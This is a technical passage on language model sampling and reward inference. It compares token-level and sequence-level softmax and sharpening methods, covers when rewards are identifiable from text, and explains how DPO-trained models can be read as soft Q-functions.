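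The same text can be tokenised in several ways that look identical to a reader. The string "blue" might be a single token, "bl" followed by "ue", or four separate letters. If every run of letters were a token, there would be eight ways to write "blue" and four ways to write "red", so a softmax over token sequences would produce "blue" twice as often as "red", even if the two answers were equally good. Hard Q-values would reduce this bias but not remove it. "Blue" would still appear 57% of the time, because it could begin with any of four tokens and "red" with any of three.

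This bias cannot sensibly be interpreted as a preference. It is small in trained models because a tokeniser normally splits a given string the same way every time, so the models learn to give other splits little probability.

Length can cause a much larger distortion. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each extra token multiplies the number of possible strings by 32,000. If all strings had the same return, more than 99.99% of the probability would go to strings of the maximum length. The problem remains even if most strings are worthless. Suppose a long answer has 500 positions with two equally good tokens at each. Its $2^{500}$ versions add $500 \log 2$, or about 347, to its soft value. A short answer with one version would almost never appear, even if its return were 100 higher.

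A reference policy largely solves this problem, because having more continuations no longer raises the soft value by itself. The soft value lies between the average return and the best return. For example, if three equally likely continuations have returns of 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.33, the soft value is 0.45 and the hard value is 1. How much a set of paraphrases counts now depends on how often the reference policy would produce them. This is more sensible than counting strings if those frequencies are reasonable.

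### Sharpening each token or the whole response

Programmers often lower the temperature $\tau$ to make a model's output less random. Dividing the logits by $\tau$ raises each token probability to the power $\alpha = 1/\tau$ and rescales the results at each position. Another method raises the probability of each whole response to the power $\alpha$ and rescales only once. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that the two methods are equivalent.

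In the example, doubling $\alpha$ over whole responses raises the probability of A from 0.475 to 0.711, while doubling it at each token lowers the probability to 0.451. The sequence-level method squares each response's probability and then adds the squares, giving A a weight of $0.475^2 = 0.226$ and B a weight of $3 \times 0.175^2 = 0.092$. The token-level method adds before squaring, so B gets a weight of $0.525^2 = 0.275$.

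The soft Q-values also show the mismatch. Halving the temperature halves the variety bonus, so B's soft Q-value should fall from 2.10 to 1.55, but token-level sharpening still uses 2.10.

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, is the limit of token-level sharpening. In the example, it picks B and ends with a response with a return of 1 and a probability of 0.175. It misses the A response, which is the best and most probable.

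Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, derived the correction that token-level sharpening needs. If $p(a \mid s)$ is the model's original probability for token $a$ after text $s$, the sequence-level method gives that token a probability of

$$p_{\text{seq}}(a \mid s) \propto p(a \mid s)^{\alpha}\, \zeta(a), \qquad \zeta(a) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid s, a)^{\alpha}$$

where $z$ ranges over the possible continuations. For $\alpha = 2$, the factor $\zeta$ is 1 for A and $3 \times (1/3)^2 = 1/3$ for B. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) notes that the two methods agree at a given position only if this factor is the same for every possible next token. They always agree on the last token, since nothing follows it.

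Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, expressed the gap in terms of the Rényi entropy $H_\alpha$. This is another measure of how spread out the continuations are, and it equals $\log n$ when there are $n$ equally likely ones. For any two tokens $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{\text{odds of } a \text{ against } b \text{, sharpening responses}}{\text{odds of } a \text{ against } b \text{, sharpening tokens}} = \exp\big((\alpha - 1)(H_\alpha(b) - H_\alpha(a))\big)$$

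where $H_\alpha(a)$ is the entropy of what follows $a$. In the example this ratio is 3 at $\alpha = 2$, since the odds of A are 0.82 with one method and 2.46 with the other. At $\alpha = 4$ it is 27. Compared with token-level sharpening, sequence-level sharpening favours tokens with more predictable continuations.

### What happens when researchers sharpen whole responses

*Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) illustrates the problem using a model that has to suggest an action. The model outputs "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door" with a probability of 0.3 each, and something irrelevant the rest of the time. Lowering the token-level temperature removes the irrelevant responses but also suppresses "close door", because the other two actions share the first word "tap". Lowering the sequence-level temperature would instead leave each action with a probability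 of about one third.

Shih and colleagues approximated this by fine-tuning GPT-2 on web text, giving more weight to passages to which the original model assigned higher probability. They tested it on 1,400 multiple-choice analogy questions, including a version in which three of the four answers began with the same word. On that version, the largest model's accuracy with greedy decoding rose from 29.0% to 31.7%, but the smallest model's fell from 27.5% to 23.0%. The method also reduced a measure of similarity to human text from 0.76 to 0.41. This was a weak test, since the language-model training used a horizon of only eight tokens and the analogy test used a mild response-level temperature of 0.95.

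Karan and Du changed only how they sampled from the model. Their program drafts some text, picks a random position and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps either the old or the new version, using a rule based on their probabilities. This is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution whose partition function nobody can compute. The rule uses only the ratio of the two probabilities, so the partition function cancels.

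Suppose the program drafts complete responses to the four-response prompt with token-level sharpening at $\alpha = 2$, so 45.1% of the drafts are the A response. Under the rule, it always accepts a change from a B response to the A response, but accepts the reverse change only one third of the time. After enough drafts, the probability of A settles at 71.1%, the value given by the sequence-level formula.

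In their experiments, Karan and Du used $\alpha = 4$ and built each response in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten attempted revisions per block. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with standard sampling and 74.8% with sharpened responses. A version trained by reinforcement learning on similar problems scored 78.5%. On the programming test HumanEval, the sharpened responses scored 57.3% and the trained version scored 53.7%. The method generated nearly nine times as many tokens as standard sampling.

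Much of this improvement does not require sharpening whole responses. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, compared the two levels directly. Their own method writes 64 drafts in parallel and repeatedly replaces drafts that have low weights with copies of better ones. These are the percentages of MATH500 problems solved, with $\alpha = 4$ for all the sharpened versions:

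| Model | Standard sampling | Sharpening tokens | Sharpening responses, Karan and Du's method | Sharpening responses, Power-SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.6 | 74.0 | 76.2 | 77.8 |

For the first three models, token-level sharpening achieves 60% to 73% of the total gain with almost no extra computation. Sharpening whole responses adds 3 to 9 points. On these problems, Power-SMC took 1.5 to 3.1 times as long as standard sampling, and Karan and Du's method took 16 to 28 times as long.

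Sharpening can also lower scores. On HumanEval, Qwen3-4B scored 46.8% with standard sampling, 40.8% with token-level sharpening and 45.7% with Karan and Du's method. Azizi and colleagues suggest that strong sharpening from the first token cuts the model's reasoning short. Power-SMC, which increases $\alpha$ gradually over the first 100 tokens, scored 50.6%.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found smaller benefits when they compared Karan and Du's method with a more demanding baseline, ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which is already somewhat sharpened. On MATH-500, the method scored 2.35 to 3.50 points higher across three models. On problems from AIME, a harder maths competition, it brought no consistent gain. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

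The AIME result could reflect a problem with sharpening itself or with the sampler. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that favours probable responses may also favour repetition. But the responses could be up to 8,192 tokens long, and ten revisions per block may have been too few for the sampler to reach the intended distribution. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the standard sampler wastes much of its computation, because sharpening whole responses changes the model's behaviour mainly at a few uncertain positions, while the sampler chooses where to rewrite at random.

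Zhang and colleagues also showed that a few token choices can greatly affect accuracy. They had a base model write AIME solutions, but wherever its most probable token differed from that of a version trained by reinforcement learning, they used the trained version's token. These substitutions, which sharpening did not produce, affected about 4% of positions and raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%.

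Tomihari and Sato showed that the sharpened distribution over responses is the optimal policy for reinforcement learning with a reference penalty, if the reward is the model's own log-probability for the response. With a penalty of strength $\tau$, the exponent is $\alpha = 1 + 1/\tau$. Sharpening therefore helps only to the extent that likely responses are good ones. A model's most likely solution is often right on moderately hard problems, but on very hard ones it may be a common mistake.

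### When the model cannot represent the right logits

Even with the right temperature, the conversion assumes that a model can give any logit to any token after any text. Suppose a model must use each token's immediate reward as its logit. In the example, all the reward comes at the end-of-sequence token, so A and B both have a logit of 0 and the model picks each half the time. After A, ending the response is the only option, so the end-of-sequence token has a probability of 1 whether its reward is 2 or 200, and the returns have no effect on the output.

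This is an example of the label bias problem, which results from local normalisation. In a locally normalised model, the probabilities at each position must add up to one, so every text passes all its probability on to its continuations, however bad they are. In a globally normalised model, only the probabilities of complete responses must add up to one, so a high reward at the end can increase the probability of every token that led to it. The taxi-route model of Ziebart and colleagues is globally normalised.

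The name "label bias" comes from programs that label the items in a sequence, such as the words of a sentence with their parts of speech. If only one label can follow the current one, a locally normalised program gives that next label a probability of 1 whatever the next word is, so the next word can't make the earlier label less likely.

This problem affects chatbots less because they receive the whole prompt before writing anything. A locally normalised model can then give the right probabilities by using soft Q-values, which include later rewards in the first logit. The bias returns if the network is too small or has learned too little to predict those rewards. Lin and colleagues proved, under a standard complexity assumption, that no compact token-by-token model can make this prediction for the hardest distributions.

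A distribution can also be easy to represent but hard to learn token by token. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* tested this on random 30-bit strings that all contained a fixed pattern. The researchers trained an ordinary token-by-token model. They then built a globally normalised model by multiplying the first model's probabilities by a factor that depended on features of the whole string, including whether it contained the pattern. Finally, they trained a new token-by-token model to imitate the global one.

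With 500 training strings, the new model produced the pattern more than 200 times as often as the original, but with 20,000 the two produced it about equally often. The new model was also locally normalised, so local normalisation did not prevent it from representing the pattern. The original needed more examples to learn it. The comparison favoured the global model, because the researchers had specified the pattern for it in advance.

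When no available model matches the true distribution, which statisticians call misspecification, more data may not help. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measuring error as the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions over responses. If one of the available models is exactly right, the error of next-token training shrinks as the data grow, and the guaranteed bound on it does not depend on the length of the responses. But if the best available model has an error of $\varepsilon^2$, next-token training can choose one whose error is roughly $\varepsilon^2 H$, where $H$ is the number of tokens in a response. The error can grow with $H$ in this way until the model is of little use.

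Suppose, for example, that every response has 500 tokens, and that one response in 1,000 is in Welsh and the rest are in English. Of two available models, the first is perfect in English, but its log-probability in Welsh falls short of the ideal by an average of 1 per token. The second falls short by 0.0008 per token in both languages. The average shortfall per response is 0.5 for the first model and 0.4 for the second, so next-token training selects the second. The second model makes small errors in every response, though, but the first goes wrong in only one in 1,000. In longer responses, the second model's errors accumulate further, while the first still fails only in Welsh.

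Maximising the likelihood of whole responses would not change this choice, since a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that any method minimising a sum of token-by-token losses can have error that grows in proportion to length. Another statistical method avoids this growth in principle but is impractical to compute. They also proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can come close to eliminating the growth for models whose logits are weighted sums of fixed features. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, extra computation can reduce the growth by any constant factor.

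Whether a set of models is misspecified can depend on which scores a researcher assumes are simple, those of tokens or those of whole responses. In the experiment with binary strings, one yes-or-no feature of the whole string describes the distribution almost perfectly. Token logits for the same distribution have to depend on how much of the pattern has already appeared and how many digits remain. Assuming simple scores for responses is therefore different from assuming simple scores for tokens, even though unrestricted scores at either level could describe the same distributions.

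## What reward text can reveal at each level

Suppose an observer knows exactly how often people would write each possible response to a prompt. If people choose among whole responses according to a Boltzmann model, the observer can assume a temperature and work out from these frequencies how much better one response is than another. The observer can't work out how much each token contributed, because every way of dividing a response's return among its tokens fits the frequencies equally well. A token reward inferred from text therefore depends on an assumption about how the return is divided.

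### Solving for the reward

Rearranging the sequence-level formula gives a response's return in terms of its probability:

$$R(x,y) = \tau \log p(y \mid x) + C(x)$$

The constant $C(x)$ equals $\tau \log Z(x)$. An observer can't recover it from text, because adding 10 to the return of every response to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged. For the prompt with four possible responses, the A response has probability 0.475 and "B c" has probability 0.175. At a temperature of 1, the logarithm of their ratio shows that the A response's return is higher by 1, but returns of 102 and 101 would fit as well as 2 and 1. The observer therefore can't compare returns across prompts, for example to learn whether people value good medical advice more than good limericks.

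The observer can measure these gaps only because people sometimes choose worse responses. If everyone wrote the A response, the observer would learn that no other response is better, but not whether A is better than the others or by how much. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a constant reward explains the behaviour of any perfect optimiser, since it makes every choice optimal.

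At the token level, the soft Bellman equation gives

$$r(s,a) = \tau \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s')$$

where $V(s')$ is zero if $a$ is the end-of-sequence token. Cao and colleagues proved that the observed probabilities place no restriction on the other values of $V$. Whatever numbers one picks for them, exactly one token reward produces both those soft values and the observed behaviour.

Counting the unknowns in the example shows why. There are nine token rewards: one each for A, B, c, d and e, and one for the end-of-sequence token in each of the four responses. The probabilities give only three independent numbers, one for the choice between A and B and two for the choice among c, d and e. That leaves six free numbers, one for each partial text, including the prompt.

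### Why only the division is open

These free numbers can change how a return is divided, but not which response has the higher return. To see this, take two token rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ that give every complete response to a prompt the same return. For any partial text $s_t$, add up the differences between them over the tokens written so far:

$$\Phi(s_t) = \sum_{i<t} \big[ r_1(s_i,y_i) - r_2(s_i,y_i) \big]$$

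Only one sequence of tokens leads from the prompt to a given text, so this sum depends on nothing but the text. Appending a token $a$ increases the sum by the difference for that token, which means that

$$r_1(s,a) = r_2(s,a) + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential-based shaping. The function $\Phi$ is zero at the prompt, because there are no tokens to sum over, and zero at every complete response, because the returns are equal. Conversely, shaping with any such function leaves every return unchanged, since the intermediate values cancel along the response. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ give returns that differ by the same constant for every response, $\Phi$ equals that constant, instead of zero, at every complete response.

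If we knew the exact probabilities of human responses, we could determine their returns, except for the temperature and a constant for each prompt. We would still have to choose a convention for dividing each return among the tokens.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed that shaping is almost the only ambiguity for a Boltzmann chooser, with either hard or soft values. The other ambiguity comes from shifting reward between random outcomes of the same action while keeping the average fixed. It doesn't arise with text, because appending a given token to a given text always produces the same result.

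Text allows more freedom than many other decision processes in how the return is divided among steps. On a road network, two routes can merge before the last road. That road's reward is then the same for both, so it can't account for a difference between their returns. Different partial texts never merge, so the whole return can always be assigned to the last token.

Asking people to compare complete responses wouldn't show how reward is divided among tokens either. Skalse and colleagues proved that even unlimited Boltzmann comparisons of complete sequences determine the reward only up to shaping. Comparisons of fragments, down to single steps, would determine every reward, but people would have to judge each fragment only by the reward it earns and ignore what might follow. Someone comparing "The answer is" with "I would rather" could hardly avoid thinking about how each sentence might end.

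### Three rewards for the same text

The table shows three ways to divide the example's returns. All three produce the same four responses with the same probabilities at a temperature of 1.

| Where the reward goes | A | end after A | B | c after B | end after "B c" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| End-of-sequence token | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Log-probability of each token | −0.744 | 0 | −0.645 | −1.099 | 0 |

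In the last row, the returns are −0.744 and −1.744. Both are lower than in the other rows by 2.744, the prompt constant, so the A response's return is still 1 higher.

For the first token, A's reward is 1 higher than B's in the first row, the same in the second, and 0.10 lower in the third. Whether writers prefer A or B as a token therefore depends on a choice that no text can confirm or refute.

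### What each convention adds

The usual choice is to put the whole reward at the end. This requires the fewest assumptions about the tokens, but a token with zero reward can still be important. If B always led to disaster, its reward under this convention would still be zero.

The log-probability convention sets $V$ to zero everywhere. The reward is then the token's advantage, which is its soft Q-value minus the soft value of the text before it. With a reference policy, the reward becomes $\tau \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this form can represent every preference over complete responses that a general token reward can. They also observed that the shift in a model's logits that leaves its probabilities unchanged acts as the shaping function.

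Under this convention, every partial text has the same value, so a writer has no reason to look ahead. Choosing each token for its immediate reward would produce the same text as planning the whole response. Cao and colleagues therefore describe assuming a constant value function as treating the demonstrator as myopic. This assumption can't fit the text badly, but a good fit doesn't show whether the writer really planned.

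In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) score text with a shaped version of a trained model's log-probability. They acknowledge that even full knowledge of an expert's policy would not reveal the true token reward. Their accuracy guarantee for the reward therefore applies to comparisons between complete responses, where the shaping cancels.

Another approach is to penalise large rewards and choose the division with the smallest penalty. Suppose the penalty is the sum of squared token rewards and the returns stay at 2 and 1. In the A response, A and the ending then each get a reward of 1. On the other branch, B gets 0.6 and each later token gets 0.2. B gets more because its reward counts towards three responses but is penalised only once. The penalty gives a unique answer, but it favours spreading rewards thinly and placing them on shared tokens, a preference the writer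 may not share.

Many older methods instead assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of motorway miles in a route. This convention is different because it limits which returns are possible, so the data can show that it is false. The same limit can sometimes make it possible to determine the rewards of individual tokens.

### How shared features can settle the division

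Suppose a prompt allows the weather reports "sunny", "warm" and "sunny warm", which people write 30%, 20% and 50% of the time, and each token has the same reward wherever it appears. The return of "sunny warm" is then the return of "sunny" plus the reward for "warm". At a temperature of 1, the reward for "warm" is therefore $\log(0.5/0.3)$, or 0.51. By the same reasoning, the reward for "sunny" is $\log(0.5/0.2)$, or 0.92. Only the reward for ending remains unknown, because every response includes it and it cannot be separated from the prompt constant.

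All of this assumes that "warm" is worth as much after "sunny" as it is alone. A writer who finds the second word redundant would violate this assumption. The ambiguity also returns if the reward for ending may depend on length. One could then add 1 to the reward for every word and subtract the number of words from the reward for ending, without changing any return. Features determine how reward is divided between the words and the ending only if they rule out every shaping function that would redistribute it in this way.

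Cao and colleagues show why watching for longer doesn't help. They studied processes of a fixed length in which the reward for an action in a given state never changes. Observing an agent from one starting state can determine such a reward only if there is some number of steps after which the agent could be in any state. Text doesn't meet this condition, because the state after ten tokens is always a ten-token text. Shared features help by letting the same reward appear in different texts.

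### How a second environment can help

Cao and colleagues also proved that observing behavior under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant. In writing, a discount could represent the risk of interruption. Suppose the writer has a 50% chance of being stopped after each token and collecting no further reward. The table gives the probability of starting with A under each of the earlier divisions, still at a temperature of 1.

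| Where the reward goes | Without interruptions | With interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 47.5% | 61.1% |
| End-of-sequence token | 47.5% | 55.0% |
| Log-probability of each token | 47.5% | 47.5% |

Interruptions reveal which rewards come early. If A's reward arrives immediately, the writer receives it even if interrupted, so A becomes more attractive relative to B, whose value comes partly from the variety of possible continuations. With log-probability rewards, every partial text already has a value of zero, so interruptions remove no value.

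If a response can end after any text, including the empty response, the policies under two discount factors determine every token reward, except for a constant on the first token. Nothing follows the end-of-sequence token, so comparing its probabilities under the two discount factors gives the difference between the text's two soft values. The probabilities of the token that led to the text give a second equation for the same two values, with a different weight on one of them, so the two equations together determine both values.

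A second prompt doesn't count as a second environment, because its partial texts are all new. Two environments aren't always enough, either. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the method fails if one shaping function in the first environment and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same alternative reward.

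*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies several experts who share a reward but face different dynamics or discount factors. The writers in an ordinary collection of text don't share a reward, because they want different things. An experiment could interrupt the same people at random, but they might then start putting the main point first, because a reader of half a message has different needs. That would change the token rewards, so the calculation would no longer apply.

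### The cost of assuming the wrong level

The discussion so far assumed that the observer had the right choice model. An observer can also get the returns wrong by reading choices among whole responses as choices between tokens, or the reverse. Any set of positive token probabilities fits both a softmax over responses and a token-level softmax over hard Q-values. The two models infer different returns from them:

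$$R_{\text{soft}} = \tau \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t) + C(x)$$

$$R_{\text{hard}} = \tau \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\max_a \pi(a \mid s_t)} + C'(x)$$

The second formula compares each token with the most probable one at that position. Greedy decoding always finds a response with the highest inferred return on the hard-value reading, whereas on the sequence-level reading the most probable complete response has the highest inferred return.

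In the example, the A response is always better than each B response by 1. At a temperature of 1, the two observers infer the following gaps.

| How the writer really chooses | Probability of A | Gap inferred from a softmax over responses | Gap inferred from hard Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over responses | 47.5% | 1 | −0.10 |
| Softmax over hard Q-values at each token | 73.1% | 2.10 | 1 |

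In the first row, the hard-value observer sees B slightly more often than A and concludes that A leads to something 0.10 worse. In the second row, the writer splits B's 26.9% among three responses, so each has a probability of 9.0%. The sequence-level observer infers from this that they are bad and estimates a gap more than twice the true one.

Both errors equal $\log 3$, because B leads to three equally good responses and A leads to one. If B led to 1,000 equally good phrasings, both errors would be $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$.

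Getting the temperature wrong is less serious because it multiplies every gap by the same positive number, so the better response still looks better. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping and positive scaling, leaving aside changes that average out over random outcomes. The first row of the table fails this test because the inferred reward favours policies that start with B.

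Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the reward. For text, the size of the reward error depends on how much the variety of continuations differs between the tokens being compared, and a model can fit the data well even when this error is large.

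Changing the options would distinguish the two kinds of writer. If "B d" and "B e" were no longer allowed, a writer who chooses among whole responses would go from picking A 47.5% of the time to 73.1%, while one who judges tokens by their best continuation would pick A 73.1% of the time both before and after the change. Bobu and colleagues ran a test of this kind with routes on a grid, and it would be fairly easy to run one on writing.

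### What does a human writer choose?

Writers don't literally choose from a tokeniser's vocabulary, since they don't know where its tokens begin and end. The question is whether their choices behave more like many local decisions or one decision about the finished text.

A local model fits typing slips better, because a person who types "teh" did not compare whole messages with and without the typo. If the typo occurs once in 1,000 attempts, a Boltzmann observer at a temperature of 1 infers that the correct spelling is worth 6.9 more than the typo. For a typist who makes it once in a million attempts, the observer infers a difference of 13.8. The two typists may dislike the typo equally, so the gap between these figures measures typing skill.

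Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes replacing the fixed rationality parameter $\beta$ with a function of the state. An observer could then assume people are less reliable on awkward words. But this adds an unknown for every partial text, and a frequent error could mean either a high temperature or a small loss. The observer needs other information, such as typing tests, to tell which.

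A joke's set-up makes little sense unless the writer has the punchline in mind. Such planning is good evidence against a writer who considers only the quality of the next word. But it doesn't favour choice between whole texts over token-level choice, because hard and soft Q-values both include future rewards.

The harder problem for either model is how far ahead people look, since nobody can consider every possible continuation. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes limited, subconscious lookahead as more plausible. It also notes that linguists faced a similar choice in the 1990s, when Optimality Theory replaced complicated step-by-step procedures for generating language with direct descriptions of what those procedures seemed designed to achieve. A whole-text model can be the simpler description even if people don't produce text that way.

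Revision is a better argument for treating the whole text as the unit. Someone who rewrites a paragraph and keeps the better version is doing roughly what Karan and Du's sampler does. With enough rewrites and the right rule for keeping them, the result would follow a softmax over whole responses, however the first draft was written, but real writers stop much sooner. A heavily edited essay is probably closer to that distribution than a text message is, so the best unit may depend on the kind of writing. The finished text doesn't show how much the writer revised it, though a record of keystrokes and deletions would.

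Both models also treat separate responses as independent choices, which ignores habit. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, illustrate this with a person who walks to work by a slightly longer route four days in a row. If the observer already knows the person's reward, a Boltzmann model over routes learns nothing from this and still predicts the shorter route on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan instead suppose that people choose a whole policy, with probability

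$$p(\pi) \propto \exp(\beta J(\pi))$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return. After four days, this model predicts the longer route again.

They tested the idea on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchen layouts, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted players' next actions no better than chance. The policy model did nearly as well as a model trained on many other human games, and it adapted to each player in less than three minutes. This is strong evidence that habits matter in that game, but the researchers knew the reward and did not test whether their model infers rewards more accurately.

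The difference could be large for writing. Suppose someone misspells "receive" in all ten of their messages, and the misspelling makes each message worse by 1. At a temperature of 1, a writer who chose the spelling separately for each message would misspell it 26.9% of the time, so the probability of ten misspellings would be about two in a million. An observer who can revise the reward will conclude that the writer likes the misspelling. Suppose instead that the writer chose once between always misspelling the word and always spelling it correctly, valuing each habit by its average return per message. The probability of ten misspellings is then 26.9%, and the observer has no strong reason to revise the reward.

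Even with plenty of text, an observer who wants to learn both the reward and the writer's unit of choice has to bring in knowledge of how people write from another source. Skalse and Abate cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that when an algorithm that prefers simple explanations tries to learn both a reward and a model of behaviour from a single stream of actions, some of its possible solutions are always degenerate.

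Pooling text from many writers makes their individual habits harder to see. If half the writers always answer a question "Yes" and the other half always answer "No", the pooled responses look like they came from one writer who is indifferent between the two answers. A softmax over responses fits these frequencies exactly and assigns both answers the same return, although nobody is indifferent. An observer would need to know which responses came from the same person to discover the two firm opinions.

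## Preference-trained models as soft Q-functions

Chatbot developers often learn what people value by showing them two responses and asking which is better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on these choices without building a separate reward model. Its inventors derived it on the sequence-level reading in 2023, and some of them derived it again on the token-level reading a year later. Both derivations lead to the same training procedure, but in the token-level one, the trained model's logits can also be read as soft Q-values, and the change in a token's log-probability from training as a reward for that token. This interpretation is exact for a perfectly trained model. In real models, the token rewards carry some information but are unreliable.

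### The whole response as one action

Classical RLHF first trains a reward model to predict people's choices and then trains a language model against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, merged the two stages. They started from the ideal result of training with a reference penalty, in which a response's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(R(x,y)/\tau)$, and solved for the return:

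$$R(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, but here nobody needs to. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their returns. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\tau \log Z(x)$ cancels:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\!\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

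The DPO loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, averaged over the comparisons. (The DPO papers write $\beta$ for $\tau$, the opposite of the rationality parameter $\beta = 1/\tau$.)

For the prompt with four possible responses, suppose again that the reference policy picks A or B with equal probability and, after B, picks c, d or e with equal probability. At a penalty strength of 1, the ideal model raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.731, a log-ratio of 0.38, and lowers that of "B c" from 0.167 to 0.090, a log-ratio of −0.62. The log-ratios differ by 1, the true gap between the returns, which implies that people prefer A to "B c" 73.1% of the time.

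Each DPO update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The update is weighted by the probability the model currently gives to the wrong choice. This weight is 0.5 at the start, when the model is identical to the reference policy. Once the gap has reached 1, a comparison that favours A has a weight of 0.27, while one that favours "B c" has a weight of 0.73. If people choose A 73.1% of the time, the updates cancel on average and the gap stops growing. If they always choose A, the gap keeps growing because no updates favour "B c".

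### The same loss from token rewards

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues assumed that people compare responses by adding up token rewards. With a reference penalty, the optimal policy is a softmax over soft Q-values:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\!\big((Q(s,a) - V(s))/\tau\big)$$

The soft Bellman equation relates these Q-values to the rewards. The reference policy's log-probability counts as part of the reward, so

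$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \tau \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) + V(s')$$

where $s'$ is the text with $a$ appended and $V$ is zero after the end-of-sequence token. Taking the logarithm of the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$r(s,a) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + V(s) - V(s')$$

Along a complete response, every soft value cancels except the prompt's:

$$\sum_t r(s_t, y_t) = V(x) + \sum_t \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

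Two responses to the same prompt share $V(x)$, which equals $\tau \log Z(x)$ and cancels from the comparison in the same way. The token log-ratios sum to the log-ratio of the whole response, so the loss is again the DPO loss, and training produces the same model under either account. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) restate the derivation in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* and note that it requires no change to the algorithm.

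The log-ratios are easiest to interpret when the whole reward comes at the end. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) works through this case. In this case, a token's log-ratio multiplied by $\tau$ is the change in soft value that the token causes. In the example, the soft value is 1.62 at the prompt, 2 after A and 1 after B. The scaled log-ratio is therefore 0.38 for A, −0.62 for B and zero for every later token, so B, where the response went wrong, receives the whole penalty for "B c".

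This is an attractive way to assign credit, but because of shaping, it doesn't recover the token rewards that people actually have.

### Why every language model is a soft Q-function

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. This follows from the one-to-one conversion between logits and token rewards, which works for any values.

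Logits can be read as soft Q-values even in an untrained model, such as one that gives all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary a logit of zero. At a temperature of 1, every partial text has a soft value of $\log 32{,}000$, or 10.4. The corresponding reward is −10.4 for every ordinary token and zero for ending the response. The model picks tokens uniformly at random, and the penalty only offsets the large number of possible continuations, so it isn't evidence that the model favors short responses.

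Any model is optimal for the reward computed from its own behavior, so the result does not show that a model has learned a sensible reward or that it forecasts anything. Rafailov and colleagues warn that this reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved".

Preference training could make the reward meaningful. If people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the language model fits enough comparisons to cover every possible response, its log-ratios will give the correct differences in return between responses. Real datasets contain only a few responses per prompt, so the loss constrains only the sums of the token log-ratios along those responses.

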